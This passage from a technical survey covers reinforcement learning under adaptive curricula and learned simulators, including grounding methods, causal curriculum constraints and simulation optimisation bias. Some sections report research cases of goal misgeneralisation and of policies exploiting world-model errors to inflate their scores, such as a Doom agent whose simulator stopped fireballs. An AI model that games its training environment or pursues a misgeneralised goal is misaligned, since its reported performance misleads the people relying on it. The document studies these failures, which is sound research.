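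| PCL | Choice of prompts | Faster learning from pass/fail rewards | None described in the abstract |
| RLAnything | The tasks themselves | Success plus good marks for each step | None |

The goal of the update affects which prompts deserve the most attempts. GVM's theory maximises the average of log c, and its estimator uses only the right answers. If a prompt gets n attempts, the estimator divides the sum of their gradients by n × c, which makes it unbiased for any n. The variance is at most

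Σ G² / (c × n)

where G² is now the average squared length of a right answer's gradient. For a fixed total number of attempts, this bound is lowest when n is proportional to G/√c. With equal G, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 should get 83% of the attempts, and one with a pass rate of 0.5 should get 17%. VSR's rule, which aims at the average pass rate, gave them 22% and 78%. Both rules minimise gradient variance, but for different gradients. Calling a prompt "informative" therefore means little until one has said what the model should maximise.

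The formula would assign an enormous number of attempts to prompts with a pass rate near 0. Yao and colleagues add a term that moves this number towards zero, because some of these prompts are too hard for the model and others have a wrong answer in the answer key. The program makes a few trial attempts at each prompt before dividing up the rest, so a prompt the model seemed unable to solve gets another chance when it comes up again.

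Adding GVM to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 38.1% to 40.4%, and the 7B model's from 49.1% to 49.9%. The combined method's formula averages over each prompt's own answers, so extra attempts reduce the noise without giving the prompt more weight.

Reinforce-Ada deliberately gives hard prompts more weight. The gradient of log c, where c is a prompt's pass rate, is ∇c/c, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 gets 25 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. Xiong and colleagues think the usual average causes the problem because it values every prompt equally, and they do not correct back to it. One version makes the number of attempts proportional to 1/√c and multiplies the gradient by another 1/√c.

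Another version samples until it has enough right and wrong answers, up to 32 attempts in the experiments, then trains on a small group with equal numbers of both where possible. For hard prompts, this balancing already increases the weight roughly in proportion to 1/c. The paper's formula multiplies by 1/c again, which would make the weight closer to 1/c², but its pseudocode omits the second factor. This version's objective is therefore less clear than the log pass rate in the theory.

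It still performed well, averaging 47.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with four answers per prompt and 47.3% for GRPO with sixteen. Each update took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO update with four answers. Xiong and colleagues do not report the time for sixteen, so it is unclear which method improves the model more per hour. On the much harder problems that Wang, Liu and Wang used for Llama, the first version scored 15.0%, slightly below GRPO's 15.4%. When nearly all attempts at a problem fail, adding more helps little, but restarting from a partial solution can produce both successes and failures.

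PCL estimates difficulty without trial attempts. It trains a value model alongside the policy to predict each prompt's pass rate, then chooses prompts of intermediate difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that prompts with a pass rate of about 0.5 were the most efficient for training, and their value model identified such prompts 12 to 17 times faster than trial attempts did. PCL's rule is much more selective than VSR's, under which a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 would still come up 60% as often as one at 0.5.

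*HeaPA* (2026), by another team, compared a PCL-style curriculum with other methods. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the curriculum scored 50.3%, the same as Reinforce-Ada and well above GRPO. With a second set, it scored 43.5% and Reinforce-Ada scored 43.8%. *Actor-Curator* (2026) reports better results than PCL from a small model that learns which problems improve the policy, a goal similar to FPO's. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports that this small model adds 14% to training time.

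Choosing problems by difficulty does not help on every task. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent gain over uniform sampling when models practised deductive reasoning on easy problems before hard ones. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), easy-to-hard order worked best for Sudoku, a mixed schedule for grade-school-style arithmetic, and random order for programming. An easy-to-hard schedule doesn't necessarily follow the model's current pass rates as PCL does, so these results are only weak evidence against adaptive selection.

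RLAnything changes the environment the most. A language model rewrites a task to be harder if the policy solves it more than 80% of the time, and easier if the policy solves it less than 20% of the time. When a computer-use agent kept failing a task, the new version added hints about its mistakes. When an agent kept succeeding at a task in a text-based household game, the new version replaced the object to find with a rarer one. RLAnything replaces the old task with a harder version only if the pass rate falls but stays above 20%, and with an easier version only if the rate rises but stays below 80%.

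An importance weight could not correct for this, because the new task had zero probability in the original set, so its correct weight would be zero, and the old task no longer appears. The method should therefore be judged by its scores on tasks that were not rewritten. In the household game, adding task rewriting to the rest of the system raised success from 55.6% to 60.2% on familiar kinds of task and from 61.8% to 63.6% on unfamiliar ones. For computer use, success rose from 49.6% to 52.1% on familiar tasks and from 20.0% to 21.3% on held-out ones. The familiar computer tasks appear to be the 230 used in training, so the 1.3-point gain on the 139 held-out tasks is the better measure.

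## Does training on altered conditions change what the agent learns?

FPO and VSR both update the policy on altered conditions without reweighting the results to match the true conditions. Whether an agent trained this way learns the wrong behaviour depends mainly on whether it can tell which condition it is in.

### A driver who cannot see the ice

Suppose an agent must choose its speed before it enters a stretch of road. Driving fast earns 10 if the road is clear and −500 if there is hidden ice. Driving slowly earns 2 either way. If the road has ice with probability x, driving fast earns 10(1 − x) − 500x = 10 − 510x on average, so the two speeds earn the same average when x = 8/510, or about 1.57%.

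| Ice rate | Average for fast driving | Average for slow driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 2 |
| 1.57% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | −15.5 | 2 |
| 80% | −398 | 2 |

If the true rate of ice is 1%, the agent should drive fast. If an engineer raises the simulated rate to 80% so that the agent meets more ice, but leaves out the importance weights, the agent learns to drive slowly. That is the right choice in the simulator, but on real roads it earns 2 when it could earn 4.9. Longer training would not help, because the agent has already found the best policy for the conditions it trained on.

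### Which changes are harmless

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). A curriculum here is any procedure that chooses training conditions to suit the agent's progress, and covariate shift is the statistical term for a mismatch between the inputs in training and those in use. In his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang treats it as an alignment problem, because the finished policy has to fit the randomness of the environment where it will be used.

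Write h for the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The value of continuing with policy π is

V(π | h) = Σ p(e | h) × V(π | h, e)

where p(e | h) is proportional to p(e) × P(h | e). Training on altered conditions replaces p(e) with q(e) and leaves the other terms alone. Jiang and colleagues count the shift as a problem if, for some history, the policy that is best under q differs from the one that is best under p.

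The shift does no harm at a given history if that history reveals e with certainty and q is positive wherever p is. The sum then has a single term, which is the same under both distributions. For example, if the driver could see the ice, the best rule would be to slow down on ice and drive fast otherwise. That rule earns 9.92 on average at the true rate, and it remains the best at any simulated rate between 0 and 100%. At 100%, the agent would never practise on a clear road.

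When the history leaves e uncertain, e is an aleatoric parameter, and the agent's best action sometimes depends on how common each value is. Suppose the car has a thermometer that reads "cold" on 90% of icy roads and on 10% of clear ones. The table shows the chance of ice given each reading.

| Reading | True ice rate of 1% | Simulated ice rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 8.3% | 97.3% |
| Mild | 0.11% | 30.8% |

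The break-even point is still 1.57%, so the agent should drive slowly when the reading is cold and fast when it is mild. This earns 8.63 on average. Training at 80% ice teaches the agent to drive slowly even when the reading is mild, which is wrong and earns only 2. But any simulated rate between about 0.18% and 12.5% gives the right answer for both readings, so the engineer could make ice twelve times as common without changing what the agent should learn.

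This reasoning treats every history as a separate decision, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many histories. If the network cannot get every decision right, the training distribution affects which ones it gets wrong, even when the agent can see the conditions. The same is true of language models. They read the problem before they answer, so practising some problems more often mostly changes how often they meet conditions they can see, but it can still improve one skill and weaken another.

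Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, found that shifting the training distribution hurt an agent's performance in the video game Miner. Their program most often replayed the levels where the agent predicted its own return poorly. The agent scored about as well on this selection as it did with uniform training, but its average score over all the training levels fell, and adding levels did not improve its test scores. The experiment does not separate the effect of hidden information from that of limited network capacity.

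### Restoring the true odds

Grounding means making the policy optimal for the true distribution even though training drew from another one. Importance weights do this directly. At a simulated ice rate of 80%, they correct the average for fast driving from −398 to 4.9. They also let OFFER make the hidden event common in mountain car without teaching the agent the wrong balance.

Softening the weights to reduce variance can undo the correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to soften them by raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the driver in the example learns as if 16.7% of roads were icy and still drives slowly. It learns to drive fast only if η is above about 0.92. A small bias in the weights can therefore reverse a decision when the simulated rate is far from the true one.

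A simpler remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to let the curriculum control only what the agent can observe and to draw the hidden variables from their true distribution. If the hidden variables are related to the visible ones, they must be drawn from their distribution given the visible ones. For example, if the curriculum makes cold readings more common, 8.3% of the cold roads should still have ice. Drawing ice at the overall rate of 1% would teach the agent to drive fast in the cold, where fast driving actually earns about −32.5.

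Naive grounding makes icy conditions rare again, and giving the few icy samples more weight does not make up for this. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) compares two ways to emphasise hard tasks. One samples them more often, and the other samples all tasks equally but gives the hard ones more weight in the loss. Both optimise the same objective, but the second needed much more data because its gradient estimates were least accurate for the hard tasks.

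### Replacing what happens next

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the altered conditions but changes the outcomes the agent learns from. It builds on robust prioritised level replay (PLR), which stores the training levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. A level is one complete setting of the environment, such as a particular racetrack with its ice. Regret is the difference between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets.

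In a driving task, SAMPLR works as follows:

1. The curriculum chooses a track, perhaps one with a great deal of ice, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the program copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the ice on the road ahead from p(e | h), the true odds given what has happened so far.
4. The agent acts in the second simulator, and the program trains the policy on the reward and next state that result.
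5. The drive continues on the original track, and the program repeats the process from the new position.

On a mild day in the thermometer example, the program would redraw the road with a 0.11% chance of ice, whatever the curriculum had put there. The agent would then learn to drive fast. When the agent makes only one decision, this is no better than naive grounding. It helps on a longer drive, where the simulated ice often sends the car into a skid. The agent gets practice at recovering, but it still learns to expect the true amount of ice on the road ahead.

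OFFER's weights restore the original objective J(θ), including how much each situation counts towards it. SAMPLR makes the expected outcome correct in each situation, but the curriculum still determines how often each situation comes up. Both methods lead to the same best policy if the agent can respond separately to every history. If the agent has to compromise between histories, only OFFER weights each history by its true importance. SAMPLR, however, avoids multiplying weights over a long episode.

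The method also requires a simulator that can be reset to any exact state. It needs the true distribution of the hidden variables and a way to calculate or learn how the agent's history changes their probabilities. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution from samples if it is unknown, but warn that a biased estimate produces a biased policy. They also assume that the curriculum includes every condition that occurs in the world.

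Their theorem assumes an equilibrium in which the curriculum presents the levels with the worst regret and the agent's policy is within ε of the best on the histories those levels produce. At that equilibrium, the policy is within ε of the best possible grounded policy on every level. Ordinary training guarantees this only on average, so the policy could lose 1,000ε on a level that occurs once in a thousand episodes. The theorem does not show that training reaches the equilibrium.

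### Choosing between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues' first experiment takes place in a dungeon with up to eight rooms. The agent must kick open locked doors to reach the last room, where it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which from what it sees. Eating the apple earns 3 in the 70% of levels where it is correct, and eating the banana earns 10 in the other 30%. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 3.0.

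Choosing the apple is better only when it is correct in more than 10/13 (76.9%) of levels, so a curriculum that raises that share from 70% to 77% reverses the best policy.

Uncorrected PLR did worst over ten runs of 200 million steps. Its curriculum repeatedly switched which fruit was usually correct, so the agent never settled on the banana. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the general problem that an adaptive curriculum further shifts the agent's data, which already change as its policy changes.

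Domain randomisation, which drew whole levels from the true distribution, also failed, with an average return of about 1.0. It used the correct fruit probabilities but had no curriculum to help the agent through the rooms. The successful method let PLR choose the number of rooms and drew the correct fruit from its true distribution. The agent learned to pick the banana whenever it reached the end, and it solved levels with more rooms. SAMPLR is identical to naive grounding here because the hidden variable affects only the final reward.

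### Racing on black ice

The second experiment tests a case where the hidden variable matters throughout the episode. An agent drives a simulated racing car using a bird's-eye image that does not show ice. On an icy tile of track, the car cannot accelerate or brake. Jiang and colleagues drew an ice rate for each track from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15, which has a mean of 6.25%, and placed ice on each tile independently at that rate.

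This choice makes the posterior easy to compute. After the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, the expected ice rate ahead is (1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋). If four of the first ten tiles were icy, SAMPLR redraws the rest of the track with ice on an average of about 19% of tiles. If all ten were clear, the average is about 4%.

Jiang and colleagues trained the agents for 5 million steps, then tested them on Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives the average return and its standard error over ten runs.

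| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Uncorrected PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true distribution, both grounded methods, SAMPLR and naive grounding, beat uncorrected PLR by more than 70 points, over three times the standard error of the difference. They did not differ from each other. SAMPLR did better than naive grounding on very icy tracks, scoring 120 points more at 40% ice, about three times the standard error.

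Under the stated distribution, the chance of an ice rate above 40% is 0.6¹⁵, or about one track in 2,100, so a gain of 120 points on those tracks adds less than a tenth of a point to the overall average. This explains how SAMPLR could be much better on icy tracks without scoring higher overall. An engineer who cares only about expected return could have used naive grounding with less computation, since SAMPLR took 42 hours per run and the other methods about 24. The paper does not report how naive grounding would have done with 42 hours of training.

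The result for uncorrected PLR resembles the overcautious driver in the opening example, but here the curriculum showed the agent less ice than the true distribution did. Jiang and colleagues think this is because regret grows with the size of the returns, which are higher on clear tracks. The agent therefore probably expected too little ice. The experiment confirms that a shift in a hidden variable can harm the policy, but it doesn't test a simulator that makes ice too common.

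It also shows that a method designed to seek out difficulty can avoid it instead. SAMPLR computes regret from its replacement transitions, and its curriculum exposed the agent to more ice per tile driven. The two methods differed in their correction and in the tracks they chose, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes overcautious driving in agents trained against simulated vehicles that try to make them fail. It attributes the problem to a lack of useful gradients when nothing limits the attacking vehicles. This is a different problem from learning the wrong probabilities, so grounding would not necessarily fix it.

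The racing experiment also departs from SAMPLR's proof, which assumes a policy that can respond separately to each history. The driving network, as the paper describes it, has no memory and receives one image at a time, with a dashboard showing the latest action and return. It cannot count the icy tiles it has passed, so it has to act on an average over many histories, and SAMPLR's training histories contain more ice than real ones. The score of 616 suggests that the resulting error was small.

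### Edits that destroy a clue

Besides changing how often a hidden condition occurs, an altered simulator can break the link between that condition and the evidence for it. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban. At each step, a hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and whether pushing it to its goal would earn 10 or −10. The box is yellow when pushing would earn 10, which is a quarter of the time, and blue otherwise. The agent should wait until the box is yellow and then push it.

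A curriculum might fix the colour to yellow to make this easier. The hidden variable still changes, so colour, which was a reliable clue in the original game, is now meaningless. Pushing a yellow box earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, so the agent learns never to push.

Changing the hidden variable itself would have been harmless, because the colour would have changed with it and the agent can see the colour. Importance weights would not properly repair the bad edit. A yellow box with a penalty never occurs in the real game, so three-quarters of the samples would get a weight of zero, and the samples would still include no blue boxes.

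Li and colleagues give a test for which variables a curriculum can safely edit. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. A variable passes if, once we know the agent's current observation and action, learning that someone edited the variable would not help us predict later rewards. The box's starting position passes, but its colour does not. They proved that editing a variable that passes doesn't change the best action in any situation that can arise in both the original and the edited game. The test requires the diagram but no probabilities, so it could help an engineer who doesn't know p.

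Li and colleagues tried four existing curriculum generators, including PLR, on the Sokoban game and on a maze whose goal changes colour, with five runs each. All four generators failed to train the agent when they could edit the colours. Without those edits, all four succeeded and did better than training on the target task alone.

Edits that are safe individually can still fail in combination, because learning one decision may overwrite another. In a two-step example where the best policy earns 0.95, the agent learns the correct first decision from one task and earns 0.55. It then learns the correct second decision from another task, but forgets the first and earns 0.5. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting with the last decision and adding earlier ones, so that each new task still trains everything already learned.

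Garcin and colleagues found a similar problem with generators that invent whole levels. In their maze, the agent sees only the adjacent squares. Green moss tends to grow near the hidden goal and orange lava tends to lie far from it, so a good policy follows the moss. Existing generators produced levels without regard to this pattern, and agents trained with them did poorly even on the original training levels.

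DRED addresses this by training a generative model on 512 sample levels to produce similar ones. Its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels from the same distribution. A version that made random edits to levels worked fairly well when it phased in the new levels gradually, but much worse when it used them fully from the start.

DRED needs only sample levels, whereas SAMPLR needs the true distribution. But a sample of 512 levels has a 60% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in a thousand levels.

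### When training on the usual conditions teaches the wrong goal

Training only on the usual distribution also has risks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a mouse that ran to the corner scored almost as well as one that looked for cheese. They tested the mouse on levels with the cheese elsewhere.

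Training on a fixed distribution taught the mouse to run to the corner instead of to the cheese, unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was similar for a task with keys and chests, and about 1% for a task in which the cheese usually lay on a dish. Methods that favoured high-regret levels made the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one more common in training. In the corner task, all of these methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese even when only 1% of levels initially had it outside the corner.

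This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues. The mouse can see the cheese, so showing it unusual levels more often does not change which decisions are correct. It only increases the reward the mouse loses by pursuing the wrong goal during training. Weighting the results back to the usual distribution would make that loss small again, and a policy that was only close to optimal could keep the wrong goal.

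The regret methods also struggled when informative levels were very rare, because the curriculum seldom found any to repeat. In the keys-and-chests task, a method that could edit levels did worse than fixed training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own results. With the exact value, it worked well at every non-zero rate tested.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal on any distribution of levels. When conditions are hidden, the bound must also allow for the regret that no policy can avoid, which can be large, as in the icy road example. Fast driving has a regret of 502 on ice, and slow driving has a regret of 8 on a clear road. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret drives fast 1.57% of the time, which gives a regret of 7.87 on either kind of road. At the true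 ice rate of 1%, it earns only about 2.05.

A grounded policy would drive fast and earn 4.9 on average, though it would lose 500 whenever it met ice. Driving fast is the right choice only if the estimate of the ice rate is accurate. If the true rate were 2%, driving fast would earn −0.2 on average, and the cautious policy would be better.

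## How can an adapted simulator make the agent look better than it is?

When the simulator changes during training, a policy's score can rise because the policy has improved or because the conditions have become easier. An engineer who tests the policy in the adapted simulator cannot tell which from the score alone. The risk depends largely on the objective used to adjust ψ.

### Three goals for the simulator's settings

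OFFER adjusts ψ to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient. In the helicopter example, this variance includes the term 100/q, where q is the simulated rate of dangerous wind, so it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the variance about tenfold, from 9,880 to 99,880. Minimising the variance therefore keeps the dangerous wind in the simulator.

Without the weights, each sample is either 1000 or 1, and the variance is

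q(1 − q) × 999²

Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 now cuts the variance about tenfold, and removing the dangerous wind cuts it to zero. Every estimate is then 1 instead of the correct 10.99. If q started above 0.5, the same rule would remove the ordinary wind instead.

A program could also adjust ψ to raise the average return in the simulator. For the driver who cannot see the ice, fast driving earns 10 − 510x at a simulated ice rate of x, so each percentage point of ice removed adds 5.1 to the score. Suppose the true ice rate is 3%. Slow driving, which always earns 2, is then the right choice, and training at first makes the agent slower. But once the simulated rate falls below about 1.57%, fast driving earns more in the simulator, and from then on less ice and faster driving reinforce each other. By the time the simulated rate reaches 0.1%, fast driving earns 9.49 in the simulator but −5.3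 on real roads.

The table shows all three measures for fast driving when the true ice rate is 3%. The variances are for the return from one episode.

| Simulated ice rate | Average return, no weights | Variance, no weights | Variance, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.49 | 260 | about 225,000 |
| 3% (true) | −5.3 | about 7,570 | about 7,570 |
| 61% | −301 | about 61,900 | 582 |

A program that maximises the unweighted return or minimises the unweighted variance moves past the top row, to a setting with no ice. One that minimises the weighted variance moves to the bottom row. The weighted average return is −5.3 in every row, so adjusting ψ cannot raise it.

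Return is a safe goal for ψ if the program measures it outside the adapted simulator. FPO does this by scoring each new policy under p. BayRn, a method that Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, developed for robots, uses the real machine:

ψ* = the ψ that maximises J_real(θ*(ψ))

Here θ*(ψ) is the policy that training finds in the simulator with settings ψ, and J_real is its average return on the robot. A Gaussian process predicts which ψ to try next. The BayRn experiments used a pendulum that the agent must swing upright and a robot arm that swings a ball into a cup. The simulator may drift away from reality, but a policy that only works in the simulator scores badly on the robot. However, BayRn stops searching once a policy's average return over a few real trials passes a threshold. A lucky set of trials could trigger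 this, so the final policy still needs new trials on the robot.

### When someone will build the chosen environment

Changing the environment to raise the return is legitimate if the agent will work in the environment the program chooses. Engineers call this co-design. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an example in which 271 users send messages to one destination through five aerial relays. The program chooses the relays' positions together with the policy that routes the messages. The relays then stay in those positions, so the network in use matches the simulated one.

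Write ζ for the design, here the ten coordinates of the relays, and J for the expected total cost, which the program minimises. The theorem gives the gradient at the current design ζ̄:

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ × ( ∇Q(sₜ, aₜ, ζ) + Q(sₜ, aₜ, ζ̄) × ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, ζ) ) ]

All gradients are with respect to ζ, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. Q(s, a, ζ) is the expected cost from state s onwards if the design is ζ for the present step and ζ̄ for every later one. Its gradient therefore measures the effect of moving the relays for a single step. The other term accounts for the resulting change in routing, since the policy takes the design as an input.

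The full gradient is the sum of the single-step effects along the message's path. The program doesn't need the transition probabilities or their derivatives. It shifts the relays slightly at random while collecting data and trains a neural network to predict how the cost changes.

In the experiment, a message goes to the node the policy chose with probability κ and to another node otherwise. Each hop adds the squared distance plus 0.2 to the cost. At κ = 0.90, Srivastava's method reached an average cost of 15.71 over six runs. A method that learns a distribution over designs reached 16.32, and a reference method with full knowledge of the network reached 15.74. Across four values of κ, the cost of Srivastava's method was on average within 1.0% of the reference method's and 3.4% below the distribution method's. Srivastava leaves a convergence analysis for future work.

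The formula also applies to parameters that nobody will control. The transition probabilities depend smoothly on κ, so a program could follow the gradient for κ and make the links more reliable in the simulator. With the distribution method, the cost was 16.32 at κ = 0.90 and 14.75 at κ = 1.00. That difference is larger than the reduction from better relay positions, yet no real link would have improved. An engineer therefore has to decide which parameters belong to the design and hold the rest at their true distribution.

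### Why the best score is usually too high

A simulator can make a policy look better than it is even if it draws every setting from the true distribution. Training optimises the policy for the sampled settings, so some of its success on them is luck. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result simulation optimisation bias.

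Let Ĵₙ(θ) be a policy's average return over n sampled settings. For a policy chosen in advance, this score is right on average, so E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). But in any given sample, the best score is at least as high as that policy's score:

max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives

E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ)

This is true for every θ, including the best one, and therefore

bias = E[max Ĵₙ] − max J ≥ 0

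This bias again follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. It is zero only if the same policy is best in essentially every sample.

Suppose an engineer tests fast and slow driving on 50 simulated roads with a true ice rate of 3%. The chance that none of the roads has ice is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 21.8%. In that case, fast driving has the higher average score, 10. A single icy road lowers its average to −0.2, so slow driving has the higher score, 2. The higher of the two scores is therefore 2 + 0.218 × 8 ≈ 3.74 on average. The best attainable average is 2, so the bias is 1.74.

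The engineer picks fast driving 22% of the time, so the chosen policy earns an average of 0.41 on real roads, 1.59 below the best attainable. Muratore and his co-authors call this shortfall the optimality gap. The bias and the gap add up to the difference between the predicted 3.74 and the actual 0.41.

In this example, the bias falls from 5.90 with 10 roads to 0.81 with 100 and 0.25 with 200. Muratore and colleagues proved that it never grows as the number of samples n increases.

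They also tested policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on many variations of the simulator mostly succeeded. A good score in one simulator can therefore be a poor guide to real performance, though these failures don't measure the bias alone, because the simulated physics also differed from the real physics.

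Selecting among test sets has a similar effect, even with only one policy to test. Suppose someone draws ten sets of 50 roads and reports the fast driver's score on the set with the best result. That set has no ice 91% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰), and the reported score averages about 9.1. The average over all ten sets has the correct expected value, −5.3. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when someone tries ten random seeds and reports the best result. A simulator that changes throughout training provides many more versions to choose from.

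### Learned simulators

So far the simulator's physics has been fixed, and training has changed only the conditions. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action. A policy can then train entirely on the network's predictions, and it can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in them.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed this with a task based on the video game *Doom*, in which the agent dodges fireballs for as long as it can. They trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a small policy inside it, and tested the policy in the actual game. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. The table gives average survival in time steps, out of a maximum of 2,100.

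| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the game, so the policy with the best simulated score did no better than random play. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. In their initial experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber also saw a policy whose movements stopped fireballs from forming, or put them out after the monsters had fired.

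Temperature is a simulator setting, so the table also shows what would happen if ψ were chosen to maximize simulated return. The chosen temperature would be 0.10, which gave the highest simulated score but the lowest score in the game. The simulator in the driving example drifts towards less ice for the same reason, though here the missing danger is fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature by hand and got the best policy from a model that was somewhat harder than the game.

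### Training the model to help the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, went further and trained the world model to increase the policy's return. They avoided flattery by changing the reward. At each simulated step the agent receives

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

where r is the original reward, which must be positive, and p and q are the probabilities of the next state in the world and in the model. The term log(p/q) penalises transitions that the model produces more often than the world does. They proved that the expected discounted sum of these rewards never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, for any model and any policy. Training can therefore adjust the model and the policy together without overstating the result.

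For a given policy, the model that maximises this objective produces an episode with probability p × R/J, where R is the episode's return and J is the true average. This has the same form as the best proposal from the first section. The model is optimistic, since it makes successful episodes more common. If someone scored the policy in this model with the original reward, the average would be

Σ (p × R/J) × R = J + Var(R)/J

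Suppose a policy in a single-step task earns 100 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Its true average return is 1.99. The optimistic model produces the return of 100 about half the time, so the average return under that model is 50.7. With the changed reward, every episode scores exactly log 1.99.

On a 10 × 10 grid where random noise moves the agent, the learned model changed the noise to push the agent towards the goal. The agent solved the task faster than one using a standard method with the correct model. Eysenbach and his co-authors tested the policies under the true dynamics and confirmed that their objective stayed below the true return. An earlier method, VMBPO, leaves out the logarithm of the reward, and its objective overestimated the return.

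The guarantee is hard to keep in practice. Because p is unknown, a classifier has to estimate p/q by distinguishing real transitions from simulated ones, and the bound can fail if the classifier is imperfect. On larger robot tasks the penalty also discouraged exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and lost the guarantee. The policy then maximised the ordinary reward in an optimistic model. In one task, the simulated puck moved towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. The resulting policies still matched a standard method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, so an optimistic simulator can be useful for training even when it is unsuitable for testing.

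### How much error is too much?

A policy can exploit a world model even if the model isn't optimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if policy A scores higher than policy B in one and lower in the other. The driving simulators with 0.1% and 3% ice fit this definition, since fast driving scores higher than slow driving in the first and lower in the second.

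The paper proves that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, two models will order at least one pair of policies differently unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. This remains true when only nearly optimal policies are compared. But a reversal may be tiny, and the theorem does not show that training would find it.

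A second result limits the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance. No pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε in both models if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. With δ = 0.001, the exact version of the bound limits reversals to 0.09 when that number is 10 and to 9.0 when it is 100. The maximum return is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the same small error matters much more in long tasks.

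### Overestimates in recent robot simulators

Several 2026 papers measured how far world models overstate the success of robot policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), world models predicted the outcomes of 240 recorded action sequences from four policies on two-armed tasks. The baseline model's predicted success rate was about 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 percentage points, so it would predict about 18% for a policy that succeeded 10% of the time and about 91% for one that succeeded 90%. The error came mainly from failed grasps that the model showed as successful. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points and nearly eliminated the upward bias.

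*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two other world models, which overestimated success most for the weakest policies. A likely cause is that demonstrations mostly show robots succeeding, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure. GroundedDream adds failed attempts to the data and trains the model's predictions to match what happened when a robot took the same actions. Its success estimates were closer to the true rates.

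The model was useful for training even when it overstated the agent's performance. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained in the model before this correction succeeded 8 percentage points more often than the policies they started from. Training in the corrected model raised the gain to 20 points. *HaWMPO* (2026), which gives less weight to simulated episodes that look unreliable, reports an average success rate of 63.7%, up from 48.7% for its starting policy.

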